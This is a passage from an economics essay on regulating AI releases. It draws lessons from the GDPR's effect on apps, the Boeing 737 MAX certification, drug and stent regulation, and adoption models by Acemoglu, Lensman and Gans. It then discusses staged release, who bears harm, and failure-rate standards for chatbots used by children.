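Rules can discourage products without delaying any. The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and requires no approval before launch, so its costs belong under *C* in the formula. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

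Developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages weak ideas discourages good ones too. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. From this, the researchers modelled a long-run loss of 32% in the value that users get from apps. That figure doesn't include any benefit from better privacy.

Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that much of the decline happened because Google was clearing out old and low-quality apps for the first time in the store's ten-year history. The number of apps started to fall weeks before the law applied. Apple's store, where developers faced the same law, showed no similar drop, which seriously weakens the headline figures. A survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues is better evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven had removed an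 app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Weak review can cause most of the delay and expense of thorough review while providing little of the protection. The FAA took years to certify the Boeing 737 MAX but left much of the detailed work to Boeing's employees. The plane had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing did not tell pilots about it.

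In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA warned pilots but let other 737 MAXs keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The agency's analysis suggested that without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Less than five months after the first crash, a second in Ethiopia killed 157 people. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

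The benefit of a few more weeks' work on that software would have far outweighed the delay, but nobody knew in advance which part of which aircraft needed the extra time. A fair estimate of the value of longer reviews has to include all the aircraft on which that time would have found nothing. The stronger lesson is about *u*, because Boeing and the FAA knew about the fault and were correcting it, but the next accident happened before they finished.

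### What carries over to AI

| Evidence | What it suggests for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Peltzman on the 1962 law | A demand for proof with no time limit can stop products as well as delay them | Drug trials take years and model reviews have taken days or weeks |
| Philipson and colleagues on faster reviews | Money for reviewers can shorten delays at a modest cost in safety | Years of life are easier to count than the benefits of a chatbot |
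| Carpenter and colleagues on deadlines | A hard 30-day limit could lead to hurried decisions in the fourth week | A hosted model is easier to restrict later than a drug that doctors already prescribe |
| Grennan and Town on stents | Long tests can pay for high-risk products of uncertain quality | A stent has one job, and trials can measure whether it does it |
| Janßen and colleagues on apps | Paperwork may deter small makers of companion apps | The few companies that train frontier models can afford it |
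| The 737 MAX | Reviewers who rely on the developer may miss what the developer misses | An airline can ground an aircraft, but nobody can recall open weights |

The largest difference is the pace of releases. A company may sell a drug for decades, so a month's delay is trivial. But leading developers now release a new frontier model about every 49 days. If review delayed each release by 30 days, the public would be one model behind about three-fifths of the time. How much that matters depends on the size of each improvement, which *V* measures.

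### When slow adoption is best

Economists have also studied the choice in general terms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt the technology when

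today's gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

Here *μ* is the current belief that a disaster is coming, *λ* is how quickly it would arrive if so, and *η* is the chance that the industry would then be stuck. *L* is the total a stuck industry would lose from then on, which is the output it could have had from the old technology plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

The formula depends on *η*. If every industry could always switch back, the right side would be zero and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. When industries can get stuck, it is best to start with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so adoption can speed up later.

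Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. One reason is that they assume a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast improvement also makes the distant future so valuable that the loss from a short wait is small in comparison.

The model is a weaker argument for a 30-day hold than it may seem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is coming, it would take two years on average to arrive. After 30 days without a disaster, the chance falls only to 19.4%, and after two years to about 8%. Officials would learn almost nothing from waiting a month unless someone spent that month testing. The model better supports keeping a technology out of its most dangerous uses for years, which is one of the policies the paper recommends when officials can't tax each industry separately.

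### When people learn about harm only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead uses a two-period model in which wider use in the first period makes people more likely to discover a hidden harm before the second.

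Suppose a technology produces a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 3. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But full use also reveals whether the technology is harmful, and people stop using it if it is. There is a 60% chance that it is harmless and produces another 1 in the second period. Counting that later benefit at 90% of its value, the second period adds 0.54 on average. The average gain over both periods is 0.34, so trying the technology is worthwhile despite the average loss in the first period.

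If nobody can stop using it, the answer changes, because there is a 40% chance of also losing 2 in the second period and full release loses 0.38 on average. If the chance of harm is lower, such as 30%, the best choice is a partial release that produces some evidence while limiting the damage.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among Gans's examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. The argument seems right about these harms, since a 30-day review would not have shown how employers would use chatbots. The argument applies much less to hacking, because testers can watch a model break into a simulated network, and hardly at all to open weights, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

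Two objections apply even to the slow social harms. The first is that use produces knowledge only if somebody collects the data. Grennan and Town found that European doctors learned practically nothing from using stents in ordinary practice, because no system linked each stent to what happened to the patient. They estimated that if ordinary use had produced data as good as a trial's, at no extra cost, it would have raised total benefit by 15–18%. The second is that withdrawing a product doesn't undo the harm it has already done, such as the injuries thalidomide caused to children.

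Staged release is a compromise between the two theories, since it lets people learn from use while few are exposed. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar policy through a different argument. A regulator would first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. They argue that taxing harmful AI would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't tell what each of them believes.

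### Who gains and who bears the harm

The formula adds up all gains and losses, regardless of whose they are. Suppose 100 million people would each gain $1 from getting a model a month earlier, and there is a 1% chance that criminals would use it in that month to do $5 billion of damage to hospitals. The total gain is $100 million and the expected damage is $50 million, so the formula favours release. But the patients whose operations the hospitals cancelled might never have used the model, and nobody would have asked them to accept the risk so that other people could get it sooner.

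Economists often reply that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but the winners seldom do so. Liability could compensate some of the patients, though they would still have had no say in the risk. Someone who thinks it is wrong to impose serious risks on people who get nothing in return could reasonably demand more protection than the formula recommends.

Delay also harms people, though most of them never learn what they missed. Staged release reduces the total loss, but the remaining loss falls on those without early access, who may well be smaller organisations with fewer alternatives.

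Some of the benefit of testing goes to people in other countries. Grennan and Town estimated that Europe would have been 6.4% worse off in the stent market if the United States had tested as little as Europe did, since European doctors relied on American trials. An American review of AI models could similarly protect people in countries that did not help fund it, while American users and developers bore most of the delay. Governments therefore have a reason to share the work, and counting only the effects on Americans will favour too little testing.

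### Whether harm to children has a price

The second worked example put the harm to each child at $100,000. Many readers will have disliked that number, and a higher one would not remove their objection. On one view, a company has no right to expose a child to sexual manipulation to entertain other people, however many there are. Children can't consent to the risk, and adults have a duty to protect them that doesn't depend on the value of the product.

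The usual reply is that every society accepts some harm to children in exchange for other benefits, without admitting it. Cars kill children, and lowering every speed limit to 20 miles an hour would save some of them. Refusing to weigh harms against benefits can also hurt children, because a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice may be the only thing a frightened teenager will talk to at night.

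Both sides have a point, and the law often treats prohibited conduct separately from the risk that remains. Lawmakers can forbid a company to design a chatbot that flirts with 12-year-olds, and they don't need to weigh the value of the flirting to do so. They still have to decide how much testing is enough, because no test can prove that a chatbot will never fail. If a chatbot passes 1,000 scripted conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if it has a million conversations a day. A rule that allowed no failures would keep children off every chatbot, which some legislators want.

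In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose and whatever its benefits. As chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, the ban began to cover substances whose risks most scientists considered negligible. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the ban and instead required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm, normally with an extra tenfold margin of safety for infants and children. Regulators could set a similar standard for AI companion apps. They would have to publish a maximum failure rate for children, well below the one for adults, and justify it to parents.
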